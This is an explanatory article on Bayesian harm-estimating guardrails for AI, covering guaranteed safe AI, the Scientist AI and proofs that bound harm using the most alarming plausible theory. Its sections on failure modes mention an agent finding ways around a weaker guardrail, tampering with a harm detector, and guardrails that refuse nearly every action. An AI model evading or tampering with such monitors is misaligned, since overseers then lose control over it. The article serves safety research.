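# Making AI safety claims conservative when the Bayesian inference behind them is unverified

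## What does it mean for a safety claim to rest on unverified inference?

Bayesian inference revises beliefs by giving each candidate explanation a weight, then raising or lowering the weights as data come in. Several AI safety researchers want to build safety checks on it. A system would use everything it has observed to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and would act only if that probability were below a fixed limit. The estimate has an exact mathematical definition, but computing it almost always introduces error, and for problems of realistic size nobody can usually prove how large that error is. A claim that an action will cause harm with probability below one in a million then depends on a computation that no one has checked.

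In a small example with made-up numbers, an AI system runs a section of a chemical plant and must decide whether to open a valve. A pressure gauge has just shown an odd dip, which three theories could explain. A theory (or hypothesis, or world model) is one complete candidate account of how the world produces observations, including how likely harm is after each action.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the dip | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability if the valve opens |
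|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 64.3% | 0.1% |
| The valve is corroded | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 28.6% | 20% |
| The valve has the wrong seal | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 7.1% | 90% |

The prior is a theory's weight before the dip. The likelihood is the probability of seeing the dip if that theory is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total over all theories (0.14 here) gives the posterior, P:

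$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

The posterior predictive harm is the average of the last column, weighted by the posterior, and equals 12.2%. A guardrail is a run-time check that blocks an action if its estimated harm exceeds a rejection threshold C. If C is 10%, the guardrail keeps the valve shut and control passes to a fallback, perhaps a human operator.

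### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) groups several research proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It argues that testing cannot provide the assurance that society demands of aircraft or nuclear plants. Testers can miss dangerous cases. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

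The proposed alternative has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, using a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m. A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the possibilities rather than understate them.

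The guarantee always holds relative to the world model. The definition allows a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that the estimate would become correct given unlimited computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. Level 8 requires a statement of how much remains uncovered after a finite run, and Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Probabilistic inference with asymptotic convergence is at Level 6, so approximate Bayesian inference normally meets the definition without giving what they call a strong guarantee.

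Engineers cannot write a good world model by hand for a system that deals with people, economies or ecosystems, so they have to learn one from data. Many learning methods are prone to confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple and colleagues see Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over many theories, as the solution in theory.

Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original hope, set out in a thesis from early 2024, was to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped the strand for specialised machine-learning research because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. Ammann, the new director, reports in her revised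 thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the strand's £18m went into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to ARIA's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now has £59m, and the agency has also dropped a planned second phase of cyber-physical applications and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m.

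The revised thesis still calls for models that can represent both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty (which can't be assigned a probability), and for specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But proving that software is secure requires little inference about which theory of the world is true, because the code can be inspected directly. The shift to cybersecurity therefore probably does little to solve the problem of unverified posteriors.

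### The Scientist AI

The posterior is more central to the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as an alternative to AI agents. A safety case for the design followed in 2026. The Scientist AI is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it has no lasting goals and only computes probabilities in answer to questions. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. The prior favours simpler theories because it shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If it halves with each extra bit, a theory ten bits shorter than a rival that fits equally well gets 1,024 times the weight.

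The argument for Bayesian averaging is that it keeps both explanations when two fit the data equally well, while ordinary training needs to find only one. If only one of the two predicts harm, an ordinary network may settle on the other and predict no harm.

Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail for AI agents, or for other copies of itself. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action or answer causes harm, and the system would block any whose probability exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the agent will find ways around it. They claim hard safety guarantees for the design, but only asymptotically, "as the amount of compute is increased".

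### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule takes about a minute to work out by hand for three theories, but its denominator is a sum over every theory under consideration. If the theories are programs of up to 300 bits, there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Questions about a single event can require a similarly difficult sum. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the probability that the grass is wet given rain may be easy to compute, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over all the other weather that could have wet the grass, as well as causes nobody mentioned, such as a sprinkler.

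Three families of methods produce an approximate posterior, q, in place of P.

- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) walks at random from theory to theory, taking or rejecting each step according to the ratio of the two theories' prior × likelihood products, so that the impossible denominator cancels. The record of how often the walk visited each theory is q.
- Variational inference chooses a family of simpler distributions and adjusts the parameters until one member lies as close to P as the search can bring it. That member is q.
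- Amortized inference pays most of the cost in advance, by training a neural network to output probabilities for any question put to it later. The distribution that the trained network outputs is q.

Bengio and colleagues choose amortized inference because MCMC can be very slow to move between separate clusters of good theories. Only the correct distribution minimises their training loss, apart from special cases that they consider avoidable. They also concede that researchers had so far tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions, far below the scale of frontier models.

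The likelihoods are a further difficulty. A realistic theory covers only some aspects of the world, so working out how well it fits the data is itself a hard inference problem. The design uses the same imperfect network to solve it. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate the likelihood of detailed theories that require a lot of computation. They present this as a natural preference for workable approximations, like that of chemists who do without full quantum mechanics. The preference is more worrying in a safety check, because if the true account of a danger is intricate, it loses weight for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

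### Why the error has no certificate

A certified error bound is a proved, computable upper limit on how far q is from P on a given problem. The valve example is small enough to have one. Suppose an algorithm examines only the first two theories, missing the wrong seal. Its q gives 69.2% to the sound valve and 30.8% to corrosion, so the estimated harm is 6.2%, and the guardrail lets the valve open. Now suppose an auditor knows that the missing theories had at most 0.02 of the prior between them. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so they can add at most 0.02 to the total of 0.13. If they all predicted certain harm, the harm probability would be (0.00809 + 0.02) / (0.13 + 0.02), or 18.7%. This proved upper limit is above the exact 12.2%, and with it the guardrail keeps the valve shut.

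This method stops being useful with a realistic amount of data. If even the best theory gives each of a thousand gauge readings a probability of one half, its likelihood is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Even a tiny prior probability on unexamined theories outweighs that, so the upper bound on the probability of harm rises to almost 100%. Tighter bounds require knowledge of the posterior's shape. Mathematicians have proved some for well-behaved cases, such as posteriors with a single peak of a suitable form, but a posterior over programs or causal theories isn't known to have such a shape.

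Instead of a bound, practitioners have a limit theorem and some diagnostics. The theorem guarantees that q approaches P as computation grows, but guarantees nothing about any particular finite run. A common diagnostic starts several MCMC walks from different places and compares them. Disagreement shows that at least one has not converged, but agreement does not prove that they all have, because they may all have missed the same region. In the plant, for example, two walks that both move between "sound" and "corroded" in a ratio of 69 to 31 would agree despite such an omission.

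Neural networks have the same problem. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio sorts their errors into missing modes (plausible theories to which the network gives almost no weight), spurious modes (wrong theories to which it gives too much) and local inaccuracies in the numbers. Local inaccuracies are the easiest to deal with, because developers can measure training errors and put confidence intervals around the estimates. Bengio calls missing modes a "really serious danger". Anyone shown a missing theory could score it and correct the network, but sampling from the network will not find it, because the network hardly ever produces theories to which it gives a tiny probability. Bengio and colleagues compare finding missing modes to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can't be sure of having found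 them all without standing on every spot.

### Three gaps between the claim and the world

An estimate of harm can go wrong in three places, and what repairs one does little for the others.

Misspecification is a gap between the truth and P that arises when no theory under consideration is true. (The opposite case, in which a true theory has positive prior weight, is called realizability.) Suppose the dip came from a blocked pipe further downstream, which none of the three theories includes. Exact arithmetic would still give 12.2%, and more computing power would not change that. Further readings would only move weight among three false theories. Bengio and colleagues try to close this gap by putting no limit on the length of theories, so that the collection should include the true one, though they leave open how to choose the language in which to write them. Dalrymple and colleagues show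 how to bound the risk that remains. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is about 37% when ε is 0.1% and n is 1,000, and using it requires knowing ε.

Inference error is the difference between P and q. The algorithm that overlooked the wrong seal made this kind of error, which halved the estimated harm. More computation does help reduce inference error, which is why Bengio and colleagues speak of "computational uncertainty". The data already contain the answer, but the algorithm has not finished computing it.

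Search error is the gap between the most alarming plausible theory and the most alarming one that the search found. It arises when a safety rule looks for the worst case instead of taking an average. Bengio proposes rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm, an idea that he and co-authors have since developed into explicit bounds. He scores each theory by the joint probability that it is true and that harm follows. In the plant, corrosion scores 5.7% (28.6% times 20%) and the wrong seal 6.4%. With a cut-off of 6%, the rule blocks the action if the search finds the seal theory but allows it if the search stops at corrosion, even though every weight was exact.

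Bengio sees two ways to support the claim that no theory above the cut-off exists. One is to prove it, for instance by branch and bound, which divides the space of theories into regions and discards those where a computed upper bound shows that no theory can score above the cut-off. The other, which gives no guarantee, is a search heuristic so good that its failure to find such a theory "inspires confidence that none exist".

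In practice, inference error and search error tend to occur together, because the same network would supply the weights and steer the search, and a theory missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. As a partial remedy, Bengio would have the AI read every theory humans have written down. This would cover dangers that someone has already described, and the AI could then overlook only theories that humans overlook too.

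### What conservative means

A safety claim can still hold when the estimate of harm is inaccurate, as long as the estimate is too high rather than too low. An estimate of harm is conservative if it is never below the true harm probability, or is below it with probability at most δ, the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The auditor's 18.7% was a poor estimate of 12.2% but a good basis for a decision. An estimate of 100% for every action is also conservative, but a system that used it would never act.

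World models can be conservative in the same sense. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, where people are too complicated to predict, the model should list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier should check the specification against all of them. The check then doesn't need probabilities for human behaviour, but the set must include what people actually do.

A false theory can make the system less safe if it predicts too little harm. Bengio argues that spurious modes are not too worrying, since a false theory that predicts catastrophe only makes the system more careful than it needs to be, but this covers only false alarms. Suppose q includes a fourth theory, on which the gauge is faulty and the valve perfectly safe, and wrongly gives it 40% of the weight. The other three shrink in proportion. The average harm falls from 12.2% to 7.3%, under the 10% threshold, and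 the joint score of the wrong seal falls from 6.4% to 3.9%, under the 6% cut-off. Both rules now allow the valve to be opened, although q contains every theory that it should. A rule that took the highest harm probability among the plausible theories, regardless of their weights, would still give 90%, as long as the wrong seal's weight, now 4.3%, was enough for it to count as plausible.

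## How does trusting the most alarming plausible hypothesis limit the risk?

A guardrail that uses the most alarming plausible theory never underestimates the danger, as long as the true theory counts as plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out how to define "plausible" so that the true theory is very unlikely to be excluded. The "oracle" is an imagined source of exact posteriors. Their theorems use these exact posteriors, so they do not account for inference error.

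### Why an average can mislead

Bengio and colleagues begin with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging their estimates of harm gives each member an equal vote, which can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is 5.1%, about a tenth of the true figure if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate, 50%, can't be too low whichever member is right.

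The average is the right figure for an insurer covering many such cases. If someone ran this committee many times and picked the correct member at random each time, harm would follow in 5.1% of cases. But a system acts in one world, and Bengio and colleagues want a guarantee about the probability of harm in that world.

A drawback of taking the highest estimate is that, in a large enough set of hypotheses, some hypothesis will predict disaster from every action. The rule therefore needs a way to exclude hypotheses the data have discredited without excluding the true one.

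### When the data are independent

The simplest case is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data, in which every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. If the theories are distinct and countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and the true theory has positive prior weight, then its posterior weight tends to 100%, by a theorem Doob published in 1949. So after some number N of observations, it outweighs every other theory.

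The guardrail now picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability, the joint score from Bengio's earlier proposal. Write τ̃ for that theory, τ* for the true one and h for the harm probability of the proposed action. After N observations:

$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality is true because no theory has more weight than τ*, and the right one because no theory has a higher score than τ̃. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the harm probability under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true harm probability (Proposition 3.3).

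The proof shows that N exists but not how large it is. Each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's weight and a rival's, on average by their relative entropy, which measures how much better the true theory predicts the data. If a rival makes almost the same predictions, N can be very large. Once the true theory has nearly all the weight, the plain average is also nearly right, so the proposition adds little by then and gives no guarantee earlier, when caution matters most. It also doesn't cover most agents, because an agent that learns will change its behaviour and therefore the distribution of what it observes.

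### Why the true theory keeps a minimum weight

Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true theory may never have the highest posterior weight, but Bengio and colleagues show that its weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. Here, a theory gives a probability for each possible next observation, given all the previous ones. P₀(i) is the prior weight of theory i, Pₜ(i) is its posterior weight after t observations, and i* is the true theory.

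The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's weight, Wₜ = 1/Pₜ(i*), which rises when the true theory loses ground. Let pⱼ(z) be the probability that theory j gives to the next observation being z. By Bayes' rule:

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_j P_t(j)\,p_j(z)}{P_t(i^*)\,p_{i^*}(z)}$$

To find the expected value, multiply by the true probability of each z and add up. That probability is pᵢ*(z), because i* is the true theory, and so it cancels with the same term in the denominator:

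$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] \;\le\; \sum_z \frac{\sum_j P_t(j)\,p_j(z)}{P_t(i^*)} \;=\; \frac{1}{P_t(i^*)} \;=\; W_t$$

The sum simplifies because each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the posterior weights. The sign is ≤ because observations that the true theory rules out never happen, so they add nothing to the expected value. W is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value (Lemma 4.1).

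A coin toss illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it always lands heads, and each theory has a prior of one half, so W starts at 2. Heads would cut the true theory's weight to one third, raising W to 3, while tails would refute the rival, lowering W to 1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the toss is still 2.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a guarantee. Markov's inequality is the simpler version: a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of being k times its average or more. Ville's inequality, as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains, extends this from a single time to an infinite horizon. The probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Since W starts at 1/P₀(i*),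 it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P_t(i^*) \;\ge\; \delta\,P_0(i^*) \quad \text{for all } t$$

By Proposition 4.2, with δ at 5%, there is a 95% chance that the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy the stock, sell after the rise and make money on average.

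The guarantee holds "for all t", so the 5% chance of failure covers the whole run, however long it lasts. This matters because a guardrail may check thousands of actions, and a guarantee with a separate 5% chance of failing at each check would almost certainly fail at least once.

Statisticians use the same argument to build confidence sequences, which are ranges of estimates that stay valid however often someone looks at the data. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) applies Ville's inequality to the ratio of prior to posterior at the true parameter. This ratio is W up to a constant factor.

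The minimum of δP₀(i*) cannot be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only δ, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With δ at 5% and a prior of 0.01, the true theory has a 5% chance of dropping at once to a weight of 0.000505, just above the proved minimum of 0.0005. Later observations cannot restore its weight, because both theories give them the same probability.

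### From a minimum weight to a bound on harm

An example with three theories and made-up numbers shows how to use this minimum. The third theory is true.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Theory 2 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
| Theory 3 (true) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |

The last column adds up to the posterior predictive harm, 0.0135. A guardrail that compares this average with a rejection threshold C of 0.05 therefore allows the action, even though the action has a 50% chance of causing harm. The evidence so far has doubled the weight of the true theory, but that weight was very low to begin with.

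The most direct way to bound the true harm probability is to write it as the true theory's joint score divided by its weight. The score can't exceed the highest score of any theory, and with probability 1 − δ the weight is at least δP₀(i*). So, with hᵢ for the harm probability under theory i:

$$h_{i^*} \;=\; \frac{P_t(i^*)\,h_{i^*}}{P_t(i^*)} \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P_t(i)\,h_i}{\delta\,P_0(i^*)}$$

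Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound (Proposition 4.3). It can exceed 1, and then it places no limit on a probability. In the example, the highest score is 0.01 and, with δ at 0.05, the denominator is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the bound is 20. Without the dangerous theory in the numerator, the mild first theory would give 0.0007 / 0.0005 = 1.4, which is still above 1. The bound is so high because the formula divides every theory's score by the smallest weight that the true theory is likely to have, even when the theory being scored has hundreds of times that weight.

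The stronger bound uses posterior weights only to decide which theories count, and then ignores them. Rank the theories by posterior weight, from highest to lowest. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its own weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it:

$$I_\alpha = \Big\{\, i_n : P_t(i_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P_t(i_m) \Big\}$$

Here iₙ is the nth-ranked theory. With α equal to 1, only the top theory qualifies, and smaller values let in more. For any α above zero the set is finite, because each member after the first multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If the leading theory has a weight of 0.70 and α is 0.0004, the set can have at most 892 members, however many theories there are.

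The proof now takes two steps. The combined weight in the definition is never more than 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is below δP₀(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's weight stays above α for all time, and the theory never leaves the set (Proposition 4.4). The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one:

$$h_{i^*} \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_\alpha} h_i \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and every possible action}$$

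Proposition 4.5, the main result, adapts a theorem that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) about a system that learns to imitate a person. They showed that the probability of the person's true way of choosing actions ever dropping out of the top candidates is at most α divided by its prior weight. The same bound applies to the failure probability in Proposition 4.5, so with α at 0.0004 and a prior weight of 0.01, that probability is at most 4%.

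In the example, α = 0.0004 is below 0.0005, so it is valid for δ = 0.05. All three theories are in the plausible set. The highest harm probability among them is 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the action.

The i.i.d. rule would also have blocked the action, because the third theory has the highest score, but that was luck. If the third theory's posterior had been 0.005, its score would have been 0.0025, below the second theory's 0.0028. The rule would then have used the second theory's harm probability of 1% and allowed the action. The plausible set would still have included the third theory, which is the true one, because 0.005 is more than ten times α.

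This does not make the block a good decision on average. The posterior gives a 98% chance that the first or second theory is true, in which case the system has refused a fairly safe action. A small α also makes refusals far more common. In a toy experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail rejected almost everything when α was small.

δ and C are also easy to misread. δ is the chance that an unlucky run of data pushes the true theory out of the set, after which the bound may fail at any time. C limits the probability of harm from each action separately. A system that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of harm, has a 72% chance of causing harm at least once, so C would have to be tiny for catastrophic harms.

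### What the theorem assumes

#### The true theory must have a known minimum prior

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the main assumption as "a sufficiently broad prior". The theorem requires the true theory to have positive prior weight. To choose a valid α, the designer also needs a lower limit on that weight, which breadth alone does not provide. If the true theory's prior weight in the example were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, an α of 0.0004 would give an upper bound of 400% on the failure probability, which guarantees nothing.

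If the prior halves for every extra bit of description, the true theory can have at least a given weight only if it is short enough. A 300-bit theory would be very short for a chemical plant, let alone the world. If the true theory were that short, its prior would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, and for δ = 0.05 the designer would have to set α below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹².

Such an α can still be useful, because data can reduce the weight of bad theories exponentially. A false theory that is also 300 bits long drops out of the plausible set once the data have become about 20 times less likely under it than under the average of all theories. Simple false theories, including alarmist ones, are much harder to remove. One that takes only 20 bits starts with 2²⁸⁰ times the weight of the 300-bit theory, and removing it takes about 284 bits of evidence, with each bit halving its likelihood relative to the average.

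The argument fails if none of the theories under consideration is true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one giving heads a probability p above one half and the other giving tails that same probability. Each extra head multiplies the ratio of their weights by p/(1 − p), and each extra tail divides it by the same amount. The ratio never settles, and each theory's weight comes close to 1 infinitely often. Suppose p is 0.9 and α is 0.0004. A lead of four heads or four tails gives a ratio of 6,561 to 1, enough to push the losing theory out of the plausible set. A fair coin takes 16 tosses on average to produce such a lead. If the theory that drops out is the one that predicts harm, the guardrail will allow the action, even though the data gave no real evidence for one theory over the other.

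Allowing theories of any length is meant to prevent this, although Bengio cautions that the collection may include only the best theory a human could conceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still requires at least one correct model, meaning one that reproduces the true distribution exactly when the prior is conditioned on it. The paper defends this requirement by pointing to the generality of natural language, mathematics and code. These should be able to express every known scientific model because, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation that can be done by following a procedure.

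But known scientific models are approximations, and none gives the exact probability of every reading on every gauge. A fully correct theory would also have to account for the effects of the AI system's own predictions, since the system is part of the world. The 2026 paper treats each released prediction as a separate variable in the causal model, which makes the problem well defined but doesn't make the correct theory any shorter.

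#### The theories must be countable

A theory may have a continuous parameter, such as a leak rate that could be any number between 0 and 1. If the prior spreads smoothly over that range, each exact value has a prior weight of zero. The minimum weight δP₀(i*) is then also zero, so no positive α is small enough.

Programs are countable, since one can list them in order of length, so a prior over programs avoids the problem. A designer could also restrict the leak rate to a grid of a thousand values, but the true rate would almost certainly lie between two of them, so realizability would fail instead, if only slightly. For smooth families of theories, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows around the true value. Bengio and colleagues mention the theorem but do not derive a bound on harm from it.

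#### Every theory must give a probability of harm

The theorems treat harm as a variable H that is either 0 or 1, and each theory must give a probability that H is 1. Developers don't have to write down a definition of harm, but they do need a process that produces data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. If people disagree about what a specification means, different theories can contain different interpretations, and the guardrail will use the most alarming one that is still plausible.

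Trusting the most alarming plausible hypothesis can block every action. A theory can match the true one except for an extra ten-bit clause stating that the action under consideration is harmful. Both theories predict the same observations apart from harm, so only data about harm could separate them. Without such data, the altered theory always keeps 1/1,024 of the true theory's weight, which leaves it in the plausible set for any realistic α. The i.i.d. result excludes such theories by requiring distinct theories, but the general result allows them. Observing that actions of the same kind cause no harm would gradually remove a theory that predicts harm from all of them, but not one that predicts harm only from the next. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

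#### The record of harm must be accurate

Suppose a detector in the chemical plant records gas leaks. Under one theory, H is 1 when gas escapes, and under another, H is 1 when the detector records an escape. As long as the detector works, the two theories predict the same data, so even years of accurate records would not favour the theory about real leaks. The ratio of the theories' weights would stay at its prior value.

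If the detector then fails during a leak, the record shows no harm. The theory about real leaks gave this record a low probability, so the theory loses weight, perhaps nearly all of it. The theorem offers no protection from that point on, because the data no longer come from the theory the designers meant by "true".

Before the first failure, however, both theories are in the plausible set with a probability that approaches 1 as α shrinks. If the theory about real leaks counts tampering with the detector as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. It has to block every attempt, because one success could discredit the right meaning of harm.

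### Does checking realizability restate the safety problem?

Developers can't confirm that the collection contains a theory that is right about everything relevant to harm unless they already know a good deal about what is relevant to harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on the forum LessWrong, objects on this basis that verifying realizability for a system used in open-ended settings means verifying that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to address. LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, so the draft carries no authority, but its argument deserves an answer.

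Realizability requires that the collection contain a correct theory, but nobody has to know which one it is. A library of every possible book contains a correct chemistry textbook, and we can know that without opening any of the books. Finding the textbook would be much harder, but the plausible set makes the equivalent search unnecessary, since the guardrail can be safe without identifying the true theory.

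The objection is much stronger against the choice of α. To set α, developers need to know how complicated the true theory is, and broadening the collection doesn't help them find out. If they underestimate that complexity, they can't detect the mistake from the theorem. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves a related question open. It states its safety result relative to the posterior, and treats separately whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

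#### Theories nearest to the truth

The draft is not quite right that the guarantee has no approximate fallback when realizability fails. Bengio and colleagues note that with i.i.d. data, the posterior still converges when the true theory is missing from the collection. It settles on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which are the ones that predict the observations best. The guardrail's estimate is then at least the harm probability under whichever of these theories has the most posterior weight at the time. In the coin example, the two theories are equally close to the truth, so they share all the weight, but which one has more keeps changing.

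The theory that best predicts observations may predict disasters poorly. Suppose an explosion has a true probability of one in a million per observation. A theory that assigns it a probability of one in a billion has a relative entropy of about 0.000006 from the truth. A theory that assigns the explosion the correct probability, but assigns 51% to an everyday event with a true probability of 50%, has a relative entropy of about 0.0002, or 34 times as much. The posterior will concentrate on the first theory, which underestimates the explosion's probability by a factor of a thousand.

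Bengio and colleagues offer no such fallback for data that are not i.i.d., and their proof does not supply one. The proof requires the true probability of each observation to cancel with the probability that theory i* assigns it. If i* is only close to the truth, these probabilities differ, so the inverse weight can rise on average at each step. Over a long run, even small differences may push i* out of the plausible set.

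The guardrail gives a safe answer whenever some theory in the plausible set predicts at least as much harm as there really is, even if that theory is wrong about everything else. This is a weaker condition than the proof assumes. A designer could deliberately include pessimistic theories to meet it, but the theorem limits only how far the true theory's weight can fall, and a pessimistic theory that predicts the data badly will eventually drop out of the set.

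#### Partial theories

Bengio and colleagues would prefer to do without complete theories. People considering a risky decision tell themselves cautious stories about what could go wrong, and these stories leave out nearly everything about the world. One such story is that corroded valves can burst when opened under pressure. It doesn't give a probability for tomorrow's weather or the price of chlorine, and it can be true even if every complete theory in the collection is false.

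A bound that worked with partial theories could remove the need to give positive prior weight to a single model that is right about everything. It would also make the calculations smaller, since a complete theory of the evidence will generally be too large to handle efficiently. But the proof of Proposition 4.2 compares theories by the probability each assigns to all the data, and a partial theory, such as one about valves, doesn't assign a probability to most of it. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial theories as an open problem.

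## What is left of the bound when the posterior is only approximate?

A real guardrail has to build its plausible set from an approximate posterior q. The harm bound still holds if the true theory i* is in that set and, as with exact weights, i* is certain to be in it whenever

$$q_t(i^*) \ge \alpha$$

The guarantee therefore depends on how much weight q gives to one particular theory, and nobody knows which one. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems. The derivations below are elementary and do not come from their paper.

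### When every weight is nearly right

Suppose q is within a factor eᶜ of P for every theory. The true theory's exact weight stays above δP₀(i*) with probability at least 1 − δ, so

$$q_t(i^*) \;\ge\; e^{-c}\,P_t(i^*) \;\ge\; e^{-c}\,\delta\,P_0(i^*)$$

The guarantee still holds if the designer divides α by eᶜ. In the example with three theories, the true theory had a prior of 0.01 and δ was 0.05, so any α below 0.0005 was valid. If q may be wrong by a factor of ten, α has to be below 0.00005. A smaller α means a larger plausible set and more false alarms. With a leading weight of 0.70, reducing α from 0.0004 to 0.00004 raises the maximum size of the set from 892 theories to 8,917.

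The error bound has to hold at every step, because the original guarantee covers the whole run. If the error bound has a 1% chance of failing at any step during the run, the total chance of failure rises from 5% to at most 6%.

A factor of ten may be too small an allowance for error, because small errors multiply. Suppose a network estimates the likelihood of each gauge reading to within a factor of e^0.01, or about 1%. After 1,000 readings, a theory's total likelihood could be wrong by a factor of e¹⁰. The denominator of Bayes' rule could be wrong by as much in the other direction, making the posterior weight wrong by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. To allow for this, α would have to be about 10⁻¹². Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, but the designers of the Scientist AI expect their network to underestimate detailed theories systematically.

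The guardrail also needs the harm probability under each theory, which a network may have to estimate. If no estimate is more than 0.01 too low, adding 0.01 to the highest one keeps the bound valid. But if the rejection threshold C is one in a million, the possible error must be smaller than that, or the guardrail will block everything.

### When only the total error is small

A weaker error bound limits the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the exact and approximate posterior weights. If this distance is at most ε, the average harm probability changes by at most ε, because harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A guardrail that uses the average can add ε to its estimate to cover the error.

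For the plausible set, the same bound gives only

$$q_t(i^*) \;\ge\; \delta\,P_0(i^*) - \varepsilon$$

This bound is useless unless ε is below δP₀(i*). In the toy experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the reward from each action depends on an unknown string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories with equal priors. With δ at 0.05, ε has to be below about 0.00005. If the true theory takes 300 bits to describe and the prior halves with each bit, ε has to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹².

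If q gives the true theory zero weight, no positive α keeps that theory in the set, so the guarantee fails entirely. The table shows the three-theory example with two approximate posteriors, each at a total variation distance of 0.02 from P.

| | Harm probability | Exact P | q without theory 3 | q with theories 1 and 2 slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.68 |
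| Theory 2 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.286 | 0.30 |
| Theory 3 (true) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average harm | | 0.0135 | 0.0036 | 0.0137 |
| Highest harm in the plausible set | | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

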